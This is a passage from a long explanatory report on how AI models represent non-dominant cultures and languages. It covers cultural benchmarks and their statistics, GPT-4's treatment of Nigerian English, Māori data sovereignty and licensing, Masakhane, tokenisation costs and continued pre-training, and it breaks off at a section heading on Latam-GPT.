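Uzor and colleagues attribute the high multiple-choice scores to pattern matching. The models may be picking up on wording. The wrong option for the proverb, for example, contains "strictly" and "absolute", words that experienced exam-takers tend to distrust. A model with 8 billion weights scored 96 per cent, so the options probably make the right answers much easier to guess. A simple way to test this would be to show the models the options without the questions.

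*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) suggests another explanation, that models contain knowledge that doesn't reach their answers. It tested 18 open models on myths from ten cultures. The wrong options were equivalent details from the other nine cultures, so tone was less likely to give them away. The models chose correctly 67 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance, but produced the right answer unaided only 26 per cent of the time. A probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal signals, recovered it 79 per cent of the time. If the same holds for Igbo, part of the remedy may be to find better ways of drawing out what a model has already learned, rather than training it on more text.

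The human scores in CAB-Igbo also need caution because they come from one person. The linguist gave fidelity and richness the same score on every answer, so the four scales provided only three separate measures. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that rich detail on a false premise is worthless, but an accurate, sparse answer should still score higher on fidelity than on richness, and no answer did. The averages also imply that about 170 of GPT-4o mini's 177 answers got zero for fidelity and only three got the middle mark. Raters had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt.

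*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026), a study of regional customs in India, found many more partly correct answers. It put open questions to eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 13 and 21 per cent of the answers were fully correct, and another 61 to 75 per cent were partly correct. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the studies covered different subjects and this one used an AI model to mark the answers.

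Using AI models to mark answers is also a problem. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the other seven models' Igbo answers, its language scores nearly matched the linguist's, but its average fidelity score was 0.57, compared with the linguist's 0.05. Gemini had explained only a quarter of the items correctly, so it was poorly qualified to mark them. With only one human rater, though, it is unclear whether Gemini was too lenient or the linguist too severe. Uzor and colleagues plan to have two people score 100 to 200 answers.

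Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalRiddles*, used far more human labour. They recruited 167 native speakers to write 6,191 riddles for 62 communities, and native speakers marked 68,067 distinct answers. One German riddle tests whether a model can use a fact as well as store it. It asks for the name of "the German 9/11", so the solver has to read the date in German order, as 9 November, and then recall that Germans call it *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate.

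The best model solved 79.4 per cent of the riddles overall, but no model scored above 22 per cent on those in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap with well-resourced communities. Most communities had only one or two writers, so a low score may partly reflect one person's taste for difficult riddles. In *MSQA* (2026), which uses factual questions written natively in 11 languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 67.9 per cent right.

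### GPT-4 as an editor of Nigerian English

A model can also recognise a community's language but treat it as a mistake. Nigerian English has its own vocabulary and grammar, and newsreaders use it professionally. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba (2026) adapted the matched-guise test, in which sociolinguists present the same content in two varieties and compare the reactions. He gave GPT-4 four texts, each in a standard and a Nigerian version, and asked it to rewrite them, rate their professionalism from 1 to 10, judge their sentiment and pick out named people, places and organisations.

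GPT-4 replaced Nigerian features with foreign ones, described local usages as errors and rated the Nigerian versions as less professional. It was also less confident about the sentiment of those versions and missed some culturally specific names. Agbeleoba calls the rewriting "algorithmic standardization". If a newsroom used such a tool on every script, local usage could disappear without any editor deciding to remove it.

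Four texts are very few. Suppose GPT-4 gave the Nigerian version the lower rating in all four pairs. If it had no preference, the chance of all four differences pointing the same way would be

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Running each prompt many times would show how consistently GPT-4 treats these texts, but not how it treats Nigerian news in general. The model also dates from 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times, so the result is mainly historical.

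Other evidence makes the finding more plausible. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English, including Nigerian English, and concluded that the models reinforce dialect discrimination. In *'AI Sometimes Lack Cultural Reality'*, Nigerian journalists described correcting AI output that misrepresented local names, language and politics. The checking and rewriting added to their work.

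Nigerians disagree about whether Nigerian English is correct, although Agbeleoba cites research suggesting that educated speakers increasingly accept a local standard. An editor who prefers British usage might welcome GPT-4's changes.

### What teachers in Hawai'i wanted an audit to catch

Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, asked users what a test should check for, whereas the studies discussed so far start with a test and apply it to models. In March 2025 they ran four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers, 15 of whom already used AI in their teaching, at two public elementary schools on O'ahu, Hawai'i. The state requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture.

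The teachers discussed their experiences and then reacted to real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a simulated Captain Cook who described his voyages as feats of navigation. They raised five concerns about how AI represented Hawai'i:

- It got facts wrong. One teacher noticed that ChatGPT had confused two traditional stories about the demigod Māui.
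- Its local colour was superficial. Several teachers found the pineapples offensive because of the plantations' part in colonisation, and would have preferred taro.
- It told history from the American government's side and left out Queen Lili'uokalani's.
- Its pictures of classrooms showed only Polynesian children, although many pupils are white or of mixed descent.
- It made Hawaiian culture look like something from the past.

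The second and fourth complaints conflict, since an image generator could easily become more "Hawaiian" by making its classrooms less like real ones.

The teachers sketched tools or drew storyboards rather than building working software, and the researchers turned these into wireframes, or outline screen designs. One tool would show whose perspectives an answer includes and omits. Another would put a bright warning on doubtful passages, partly so that pupils could practise spotting bias. The most distinctive was a source checker that would trace the genealogy of knowledge. It would show where a claim came from, as ordinary citation tools do, and also who had taught the author. The teachers wanted this because interpretations of a proverb differ, and a teacher's lineage helps them decide which to trust.

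A study of this size can identify errors that outsiders would miss and requirements that a general-purpose tool would not meet, but it cannot show how common they are. The teachers were volunteers from two schools, and the researchers had introduced them to AI bias at the start. The three researchers who coded the discussions were all cultural outsiders, although two of the paper's nine authors are Native Hawaiian. They report no figure for agreement between coders because they settled on themes through discussion and did not count how often each arose. That is normal for this method, but it means the five concerns are an unranked list of possibilities, without rates.

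The teachers also disagreed with one another. Most disliked the pineapple puzzle, but some in the second workshop saw no bias in it. Some teachers did not recognise the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp, and so could not have spotted a false picture of one.

### Who writes the answer key

Most benchmark makers remove disagreement before they publish. Uzor and colleagues told question writers to avoid customs with several valid regional versions. This gives a clean answer key, but it limits the test to settled matters. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025), AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues reviewed 20 cultural benchmarks and faulted six for treating the majority's answer as the truth. They also criticise letting a few annotators represent a whole people. They argue that disputes over customs are part of a culture and that benchmarks should therefore record them and accept several answers.

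Madhusudan and colleagues show how much variation within a country a national answer key can miss. They put 611 questions about everyday life to five people in each of five Indian regions, and accepted a regional answer only if at least four of the five agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer for just 132 questions. On the other 479, too few respondents agreed in at least one region. The accepted answer was the same in every region for 52 of the 132 questions, or 39.4 per cent. The usual gift for new parents, for instance, was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south and clothes in the east and west. The matching was strict, since "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers, and five people are a small sample of any Indian region.

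Agreement statistics can conceal this kind of dispute. Madhusudan and colleagues report perfect agreement between two annotators, but they judged only whether four respondents had given equivalent answers. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell universal norms from culturally specific ones and, unusually, publishes all three raters' votes on each of its 3,323 norms. The raters were unanimous on 97.4 per cent, but they were accepting or rejecting an existing label, and the published set includes only norms where at least two of the three accepted it.

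Researchers often report kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which adjusts raters' agreement for chance, can be low even when raters agree on most items, so a reader also needs the raw agreement and the balance of labels. Suppose two raters sort 100 questions into "cultural" and "not cultural" and agree on 90. If each uses the two labels equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. If each calls 95 of the questions cultural, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and kappa falls to about −0.05. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), raters of Danish questions were unanimous on 84 per cent of items, but kappa was only 0.25 because they labelled almost everything as cultural.

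Anthropologists have a method for working without an answer key, called cultural consensus theory. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, apply it to models, using value-survey data. The method first measures how closely each pair of informants agrees across many questions. From that pattern it gives each person n a competence score cₙ, which is higher for people who agree more with the shared pattern. The estimated answer to a question is then a weighted average of the individual answers rₙ:

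answer = (c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …) / (c₁ + c₂ + …)

Pothugunta and Lalor stress that "competence" here means closeness to the consensus. A dissenting expert can therefore score badly. Suppose four newly arrived teachers rate a lesson's offensiveness at 1 out of 5, while a Native Hawaiian colleague rates it at 5. The plain average is 1.8. If the four have competence scores of 0.9 from earlier questions and the colleague has 0.2, the estimate drops to (4 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 5) / 3.8, or about 1.2. The method is more useful as a warning, because it can also show that a group has no single shared pattern of answers, so one answer key would misrepresent it.

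When interpretations conflict, the Hawaiian source checker would instead keep each one attached to the person who gave it and to that person's teachers, and let the reader judge. Zhao and colleagues add that experienced community members should review difficult cases, and that auditors should record their reasons when they disagree. Someone would still have to decide who counts as experienced. Participants in one workshop wanted state education officials to oversee the system, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to let each school run its own.

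## Community control of language data

Five iwi (tribes) collectively own Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. The broadcaster has had to decide who should oversee an archive of Māori speech, which it has also used to build its own language software.

Te Hiku's work is perhaps the best-known case of Indigenous data sovereignty, a people's right to govern the collection, access and use of data about or from them. Governments often use "data sovereignty" more narrowly, to mean that data falls under the laws of the country where it is stored. Māori data stored in Wellington would meet that definition even if Māori had no say over it.

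*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) stresses that the Indigenous right to control data belongs to a group. Privacy law mostly protects individuals, but a recording of one elder also contains a dialect, and perhaps family histories, shared by many other people. Māori have an unusually strong basis for claiming this group right. The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 upholds their authority over their taonga, or treasures, and New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as one. Māori data networks and tribal leaders now count data as taonga too.

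### From elders' interviews to a speech recogniser

Te Hiku, in full Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, began in 1990 as a radio station. Its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), describes a show on which elders talked about whatever interested them, mainly so that listeners could hear the local form of Māori. Staff also took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to community meetings. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions, which set the station on a digital path and confirmed its purpose of passing on the region's own Māori.

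The station put its recordings on its own website in 2014, partly because 84 per cent of the five iwi's members live outside the region. It digitised thousands of hours of tape. When staff began transcribing interviews, the work went so slowly that they decided to teach a computer to do it. A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, but most of the archive had no transcripts. So in 2018 Te Hiku launched a competition to gather recordings of people speaking Māori, according to the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff. Karen Hao wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, totalling 310 hours of speech with matching text.

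The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) puts the archive at around 1,000 hours and reports that contributors gave full consent. This is easy to believe for the competition but harder to believe for the old tapes. An elder who gave a radio interview in the 1990s could not have had machine learning in mind, and the 2013 meeting was held five years before the recogniser project began. Te Hiku relies instead on a continuing relationship with the people it recorded and their descendants, which may be a better safeguard than a signed form but is harder for an outsider to check.

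A later agreement, signed in December 2023 with the public broadcaster RNZ, was more explicit. The national sound archive then consulted Māori individuals and tribes, and RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions that followed. Te Hiku may use only recordings that RNZ has already broadcast and that carry no restrictions, and may use them only as agreed. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings, and there must be a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names that have fallen out of use. RNZ had never before opened its archive for building AI tools.

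The recogniser transcribes Māori with 92 per cent accuracy. Researchers usually measure such systems by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If Te Hiku's figure is 100 per cent minus this rate, the system makes about eight errors in every hundred words. The result depends on what counts as an error. Vowel length changes meaning in Māori (*keke* is a cake, *kēkē* an armpit), so a missing macron, the bar that marks a long vowel, can produce a different word. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, says its tools beat those of the big technology companies. He may well be right, but testing this would require the systems to transcribe the same recordings.

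### What the guardianship licence permits and forbids

Te Hiku offers the recogniser through its language platform, Papa Reo, which other programs can call over the internet through an API. These programs include Kaituhi, a transcription website, and Rongo, a pronunciation app. Each has its own version of the kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. A guardian, or kaitiaki, looks after something on behalf of the people it comes from, including their ancestors and descendants.

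The Spinoff reports that contributors keep ownership of their data, while Te Hiku Media describes itself as a guardian and avoids the language of ownership. Under the Rongo terms, recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user chooses to share them. If the user shares a recording, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of it and its pronunciation scores, and may use them to improve its models or for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

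Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* opens the recogniser to people whose intentions fit Māori customs, protocols and values. These users remain guardians of any data they process and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Kukutai reports that applicants must sign a legally binding agreement that bans surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* similarly calls using the website to build Māori data sets or language models a "direct violation". The stated reason is that by simply opening access, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world".

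By contrast, common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and sell the software, provided they keep certain notices. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude any group of people or field of use. The kaitiakitanga licence therefore does not meet the definition, by design. Meta's licence for Llama 2 does not meet it either, although Meta advertised the model as open source.

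The CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They fall between a statement of values and a set of rules. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A university that follows only FAIR might put a well-labelled archive of Māori speech online for everyone. Under CARE, it would first have to ask who benefits and whether Māori have authority over the release.

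| | Kaitiakitanga licence | Open-source licence (Apache 2.0) | CARE principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the material | People whom the guardian approves | Anyone | Indigenous peoples should decide |
| Permitted purposes | Those that fit Māori customs and values | Any lawful purpose | Those that benefit the community and do no harm |
| Where benefits go | Back to the people the data came from | Wherever the user likes | To the community collectively |
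| Changes to the terms | The guardian may revise them | The grant is permanent unless the user breaches it | Not applicable |
| Legal force | Contract and copyright | Copyright | None |

Under the Kaituhi version, the licence "will evolve as we see fit", which gives a business little certainty. A company that built a product on Papa Reo would depend on Te Hiku's continued goodwill, much as Te Hiku depended on Facebook and YouTube when it streamed through them. Te Hiku also keeps copyright in the licence text and requires others to get approval before reusing it. Taiuru, a Māori scholar of data and technology, has proposed five further licences based on it.

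### Speech and text already inside other models

A contract binds only those who sign it, so it does not bind a company that collects text with a web crawler without signing one. Copyright applies even without a contract, but it has exceptions. Creative Commons, whose standard licences cover a great deal of online text, says that its terms do not apply where a copyright exception already permits the use. A community licence that relied on copyright alone would have the same limit, so it could not forbid model training if a court treated the training as fair use.

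There appears to be no public record of anyone enforcing a kaitiakitanga licence in court. Open-source licences also went years without being enforced in court, until a US appeals court ruled in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008 that a copyright holder could enforce their conditions. A Māori plaintiff would face further difficulties. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. AI companies publish little about their training data, so it would be hard to prove that a particular recording went into a model. A plaintiff who won might still get only money, because engineers cannot simply delete one speaker's influence from a trained model's weights.

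The legal scholar Ruckstuhl connects this position to colonial land law. Under the doctrine of *terra nullius*, colonisers treated inhabited land as belonging to no one and took it. Her term *datum nullius* describes data that others treat the same way. The comparison is clearly imperfect, because people who lose land can no longer live on it, whereas a recording stays in the archive after it is copied. Communities can still lose any income from the copy and the ability to decide how others use it.

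Te Hiku Media's main example is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) cites Te Hiku's own critique, which calls Whisper "another case study in Colonisation". Te Hiku has responded by keeping new material off other companies' platforms. Google's terms, for instance, allowed it to make derivative works from users' uploads, which Te Hiku thought could include training models. Te Hiku therefore built an app that lets tribal radio stations publish recordings and control access to them.

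Labels are a weaker remedy for material in public collections. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have attached Traditional Knowledge labels to wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels state where the recordings come from and how the community wants people to treat them. The labels have no legal force, so they work only if users choose to follow them.

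### A Waikato-Maniapoto voice

*Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (Winkless, IEEE Spectrum, 2026) describes how Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and Kingsley Eng, then his master's student, built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They set out to keep the model under community control from the start. ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent Māori, but in the standard form that schools and national television use. Keegan told Te Ao Māori News that the language's richness lies in its dialects (*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI*, 2026).

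The source of the voice is Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher who agreed to the role. She read from books for 4.5 hours, then from a list of words and sentences that Keegan's brother, a linguist, had chosen to include rare words. After cleaning the recordings, the researchers had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, whereas developers usually want hundreds of hours.

Eng tried giving the model raw letters, then phonemes, which are symbols for sounds. Phonemes worked far better because the model no longer had to learn that "wh" usually sounds like "f" in Māori. He adapted the Māori rules in eSpeak NG, an open-source tool, and compared three open-source speech systems. Piper was the best of the three, and it can run offline on a local computer.

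The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent. Researchers usually measure this by having a speech recogniser or a listener transcribe the synthetic speech, then comparing the transcript with the original text. The researchers also played human and synthetic clips to 68 fluent speakers, who identified them correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The voice was therefore good but still distinguishable from Katipa's. Some listeners were her relatives, which made the test harder to pass.

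Keegan has not released the model. New Zealand's intellectual property law would treat the voice as Katipa's, but he sees it as a treasure that she inherited from her ancestors and protects for her grandchildren. He wants guardianship to pass to her three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. In May 2026 he was still discussing this with them, and nobody had announced who would approve requests or on what terms.

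Despite its aims, the project relied partly on outside companies. Google gave it a grant that helped to pay Katipa fairly, with no conditions and no stake in the result. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated hosting and computing power for one year, after which the iwi will need money or a host of their own. A shared Māori service may help. Mathieson (2026) reports in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* that Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of a tribal leaders' data group, is setting up a storage network for Māori organisations.

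### Keegan's tests of small models

Keegan hopes eventually to build a language model for each iwi, which is a much bigger job than building a voice. Katipa's recordings contain roughly 70,000 words, assuming about 150 words a minute, whereas Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. Meta used 16,000 specialised processors, which would cost between $400 million and $480 million at $25,000 to $30,000 each.

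*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, an undated study from Keegan's university, tested whether small open models could do useful work in Māori on ordinary hardware. The researchers kept the data and the machines on the Hamilton campus. To fit the models on this hardware, they used quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. Seven billion weights take up 28 gigabytes at 32 bits each, but only 3.5 at 4 bits. In practice, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 needed five or six gigabytes of memory to run, which a gaming graphics card from 2017 can supply.

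There was enough memory, but the models mostly failed. T5, a translation model trained on English text, could not produce macrons and wrote *tngata* for *tāngata* (people). Good Māori question-and-answer examples were so scarce that the researchers used Google Translate on an English set, and a native speaker judged the results poor. After fine-tuning on this and other material, Llama 2 repeated the word *momo* until it ran out of space, and described the Treaty of Waitangi as an agreement between India and Asia. InternLM2 translated questions instead of answering them.

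The researchers then left the models unchanged and gave them a Māori document to consult, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts the document into passages, turns each passage and the question into lists of numbers, and gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Most models still replied "I dont know" or produced nonsense. Retrieval may be partly responsible, because the component that matched questions to passages apparently had no Māori in its vocabulary and could have fetched the wrong ones. The researchers judged Mistral NeMo's answers reasonable, but only the last of the three that the study prints, on why doctors and Māori patients should meet, resembles the expected answer.

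A classifier distinguished authentic Māori from machine-translated Māori with about 98 per cent accuracy. However, it might have learned to detect differences in subject matter rather than in language, since the translated examples all came from a single set of instructions for chatbots. The study's closing summary also reports 82 per cent accuracy for NeMo and 96 per cent for Whisper, but none of the tests described in the study produced those figures. The text still contains a question to Keegan about what another model's answers are like. The study is best read as a record of work in progress, and the newest model it covers is Llama 3.1, from 2024.

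The study's most useful result was that Whisper's largest version transcribed Māori so well that the researchers saw no need to train it further. They avoided sending any recordings abroad by running it on campus, but they were still using the system that Te Hiku cites as an example of colonisation.

### Masakhane's open alternative

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is a volunteer network of African language researchers that began in 2019. Nekoto and dozens of co-authors described its method in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020). They divide the work of building a translation system among content creators, translators, curators, engineers and evaluators, and argue that speakers of the language should take part in every role. Newcomers could join without formal training. They opened a shared code notebook, chose their language,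 trained a first model on free online processors and discussed its faults with the group.

The Masakhane network produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluation for about a third of them, and published its data, code and models. Someone working on Luganda could start from code written for Yoruba. Masakhane's method gives people influence by making them researchers and authors, whereas Te Hiku's requires a community's permission to use its data, which gives the community control.

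*COACT*, a guide to participatory language technology by Petti, Claus and colleagues, compares such projects using a well-known ladder of participation, with consultation near the middle and control by citizens at the top. It cites a finding that most participatory AI projects only inform or consult people. Masakhane ranks much higher while the work is under way, because its members choose the languages and do the research. Once the data is public, they have no more say than anyone else over who uses it.

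Masakhane's open approach was also limited by other people's property rights. Masakhane trained many of its first models on JW300, a large collection of texts by Jehovah's Witnesses in more than 300 languages. The publisher's terms turned out to forbid text mining, and the archive that hosted the collection withdrew it.

### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Openness helps most where researchers are few and have little money. If Te Hiku published its test recordings, others could check the 92 per cent figure and find out which speakers the recogniser works badly for. Restriction can also hinder other Māori. An iwi that wanted to use Kaituhi to turn its own tapes into a training set would need Te Hiku's permission, and Te Hiku says it is too small to answer every request. Closed projects also depend on open ones. The Waikato voice runs on Piper, which is open source, and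 Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that Te Hiku built its recogniser with Nvidia's open-source NeMo toolkit.

Te Hiku replies that equal access does not bring equal benefit. A company with 16,000 processors can do far more with a public archive than a radio station in Kaitaia can. In *Kaitiaki*, Jones, Mahelona, Duncan and colleagues (2025) argue that open data harms the development of Indigenous language tools. All of them work for Te Hiku, which gives them an interest in the answer but also more experience of the problem than most of their critics. The Māori technologist Amber Craig, quoted in Hill's (2026) *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, warns against handing data to companies that "don't care about us". Restricting access may even increase the supply of data, because people who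 trust the guardian are more willing to be recorded.

Communities also have reason to be cautious because they can open a closed archive later but cannot withdraw data once it is public. This argument is much stronger for material that is not yet online, such as dialect recordings and elders' interviews, which a community can still keep from large companies by refusing access. Those companies already have the standard written Māori they need, so a restrictive licence on it now mainly inconveniences small users who respect it.

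Some Māori institutions prefer to work directly with technology companies. Tukaki (2026), in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*, describes a collaboration between Google and Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, to improve how the app pronounces place names. This work improves Māori representation and will reach far more people than a voice that three iwi guard, but Google controls the product.

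Code and data can be shared on different terms. Keegan withholds the voice but offers to help other iwi repeat the method. Te Hiku has posted a collection of Māori speeches from parliamentary debates online, which researchers at Keegan's university used. Another compromise is to charge by ability to pay. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which legal scholars at the University of Pretoria helped to develop for African data, gives users in developing countries open terms and asks those elsewhere to share the benefits. A student in Kampala could use a data set freely, while a company in California would pay for it. The data's owners would still have to notice any breach and be able to afford a lawyer.

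## Training models on local languages

The Māori models at Keegan's university failed partly because their starting models had been trained on almost no Māori text. Languages with far more speakers have the same problem. Javanese, for example, has over 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but little text on the sites that supply training data.

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* measures this mismatch for 7,613 living languages. Each one gets a vitality score, based on its number of first-language speakers and on whether parents still pass it on. It also gets a digitality score, based on its presence in web pages, Wikipedia, language archives and the datasets and models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. With both on a common scale,

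representation = digitality − vitality

so a negative score means that a language is weaker online than in daily life. About 2,000 languages combine high vitality with low digitality, and the paper calls them "Invisible Giants". The name oversells them. The paper describes them as languages with millions of speakers, but only around 400 languages in the world have even one million, so most of the giants must be fairly small. The scores also leave out private messages, where people may use a language they never publish in, though a web crawler cannot collect those either.

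### What a split word costs

A tokeniser's vocabulary usually starts with single characters. The tokeniser finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full.

The isiZulu word *ngiyagijima* means "I am running". A linguist would divide it into *ngi* (I), *ya* (a present-tense marker) and *gijima* (run). A tokeniser trained on little isiZulu might instead produce something like *ng-iy-ag-ij-ima*, whose parts match nothing in the grammar. The Johannesburg company Lelapa AI has nevertheless built translation and transcription models for isiZulu. Pelonomi Moiloa, who runs the company, was therefore exaggerating when she used this word in the South African business magazine Acumen to argue that isiZulu is easy for people to learn and "actually impossible for machines".

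Some languages also change the letters where parts of a word meet. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Kannada words *mane* (house) and *inda* (from), which join as *maneyinda*, with an extra *y*. Cutting the word in the right place is therefore not enough to recover the original parts. The paper cites work in which a tokeniser that used these joining rules did better.

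Researchers often describe the problem with a ratio:

tokens per word = number of tokens / number of words

If "I am running" takes three tokens, its ratio of tokens to words is 1. The invented split of *ngiyagijima* has a ratio of 5, but this overstates isiZulu's disadvantage, because that one word means the same as the three English words. Comparing how many tokens the same passage takes in each language is fairer.

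Suppose a passage needs three times as many tokens in isiZulu as in English. Companies usually charge by the token, so at $5 per million, a health helpline that uses 100 million tokens a month in English would pay $500, and $1,500 for the same service in isiZulu. Less text would also fit in the model's context, the amount it can take into account at once. Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026) gives a limit of 32,768 tokens for Latam-GPT, a model made in Latin America. At 1.3 tokens per English word, that is room for about 25,000 words of English, but only the equivalent of about 8,400 if the text needs three times the tokens. Replies would also take roughly three times as long, because a model writes one token after another.

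Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) points out that a developer who adapts an existing model normally inherits its tokeniser. The developer can add local words to the vocabulary, but the model has learned nothing about them and needs a good deal of training text before they become useful.

### Continued pre-training and forgetting

The usual way to teach an existing model a language is continued pre-training, in which the developer trains a finished model to predict text from a new corpus. *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician* (2024) described this as a common strategy for languages with little text and cited Latxa, a Basque model that began with Llama 2 and only 288 million words. Later projects used far more text. AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Base Model Card* describes a Finnish model trained on 165 billion tokens, and AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B*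 describes one trained on about 200 billion tokens in 11 languages used in South-East Asia. Both models started from Meta's Llama 3.1.

A rule of thumb shows why they didn't start from nothing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total computation, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Florez (2026), in *LatamGPT*, a slide presentation from the project's team, applies this to a model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens. The result is 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which the slides convert into 39 days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 processors. That would require each processor to run near its advertised top speed throughout, so a real run would probably take at least twice as long. Continued pre-training on 297 billion tokens, the size of Latam-GPT's corpus, needs only 15 per cent of the computation.

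The saving has a price, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. During continued pre-training, the algorithm reduces errors on the new text only. The weights that hold the model's skill at algebra, say, can drift, and nothing in the procedure corrects them. The standard remedy is to mix in some material of the old kind, so that training reduces

L = (1 − r) × L_new + r × L_old

where r is the share of old material. Poro 2's corpus combined Finnish with English, code and mathematics. A larger r protects more of the old skills but leaves less of the budget for the new language.

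Languages in a multilingual model can interfere with one another because they share the same weights. In 2019 researchers at Facebook named this the "curse of multilinguality". As they added languages to a model of fixed size, the languages with little text at first gained from the others, but after a certain point performance fell across languages. A larger model can handle more languages before this happens. Related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, also benefit more from being trained together than unrelated ones do.

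### English in the middle layers

A model trained mostly on English may process other languages partly through English. The best-known early evidence comes from Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They asked Llama 2 to translate French words such as *fleur* into Chinese. A model passes its internal signals through a stack of layers, and a final step turns them into a word. The researchers applied that step to the middle layers to see what word they would produce. The English "flower" appeared first, and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. They concluded only that the model's concepts lie closer to English than to other languages, not that it first translates the words into English.

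*MEXA* (2024) turned a similar idea into a score. It checks whether a model's internal signals for a sentence are closer to those for its English translation than to those for other sentences. For Tamil, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights scored 0.02 out of 1, while Llama 3.1 scored 0.38 with 8 billion weights and 0.72 with 70 billion. A high score suggests that the model can use in Tamil what it learned in English, which is mostly good for Tamil speakers.

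Both of these results are dated, since they concern models from 2023 and 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found more mixed results in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is also an older model now. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, and separate features determined the language of the answer. The shared features still favoured English words, which made English the default.

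The experiments used words that translate easily, such as "flower", so a decolonial critic can't treat the results as proof that models force every language into English concepts. A better test would use concepts that English lacks.

There is also evidence that models answer questions about a region less accurately in English than in the region's main language. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatamQA, a set of more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about 20 Latin American countries. All nine models tested did better on the Spanish questions in the original than in English translation, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On the questions about Brazil, six of the nine did better in Portuguese. Errors in the machine translation may explain part of the gap.

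### How CENIA and its partners built Latam-GPT

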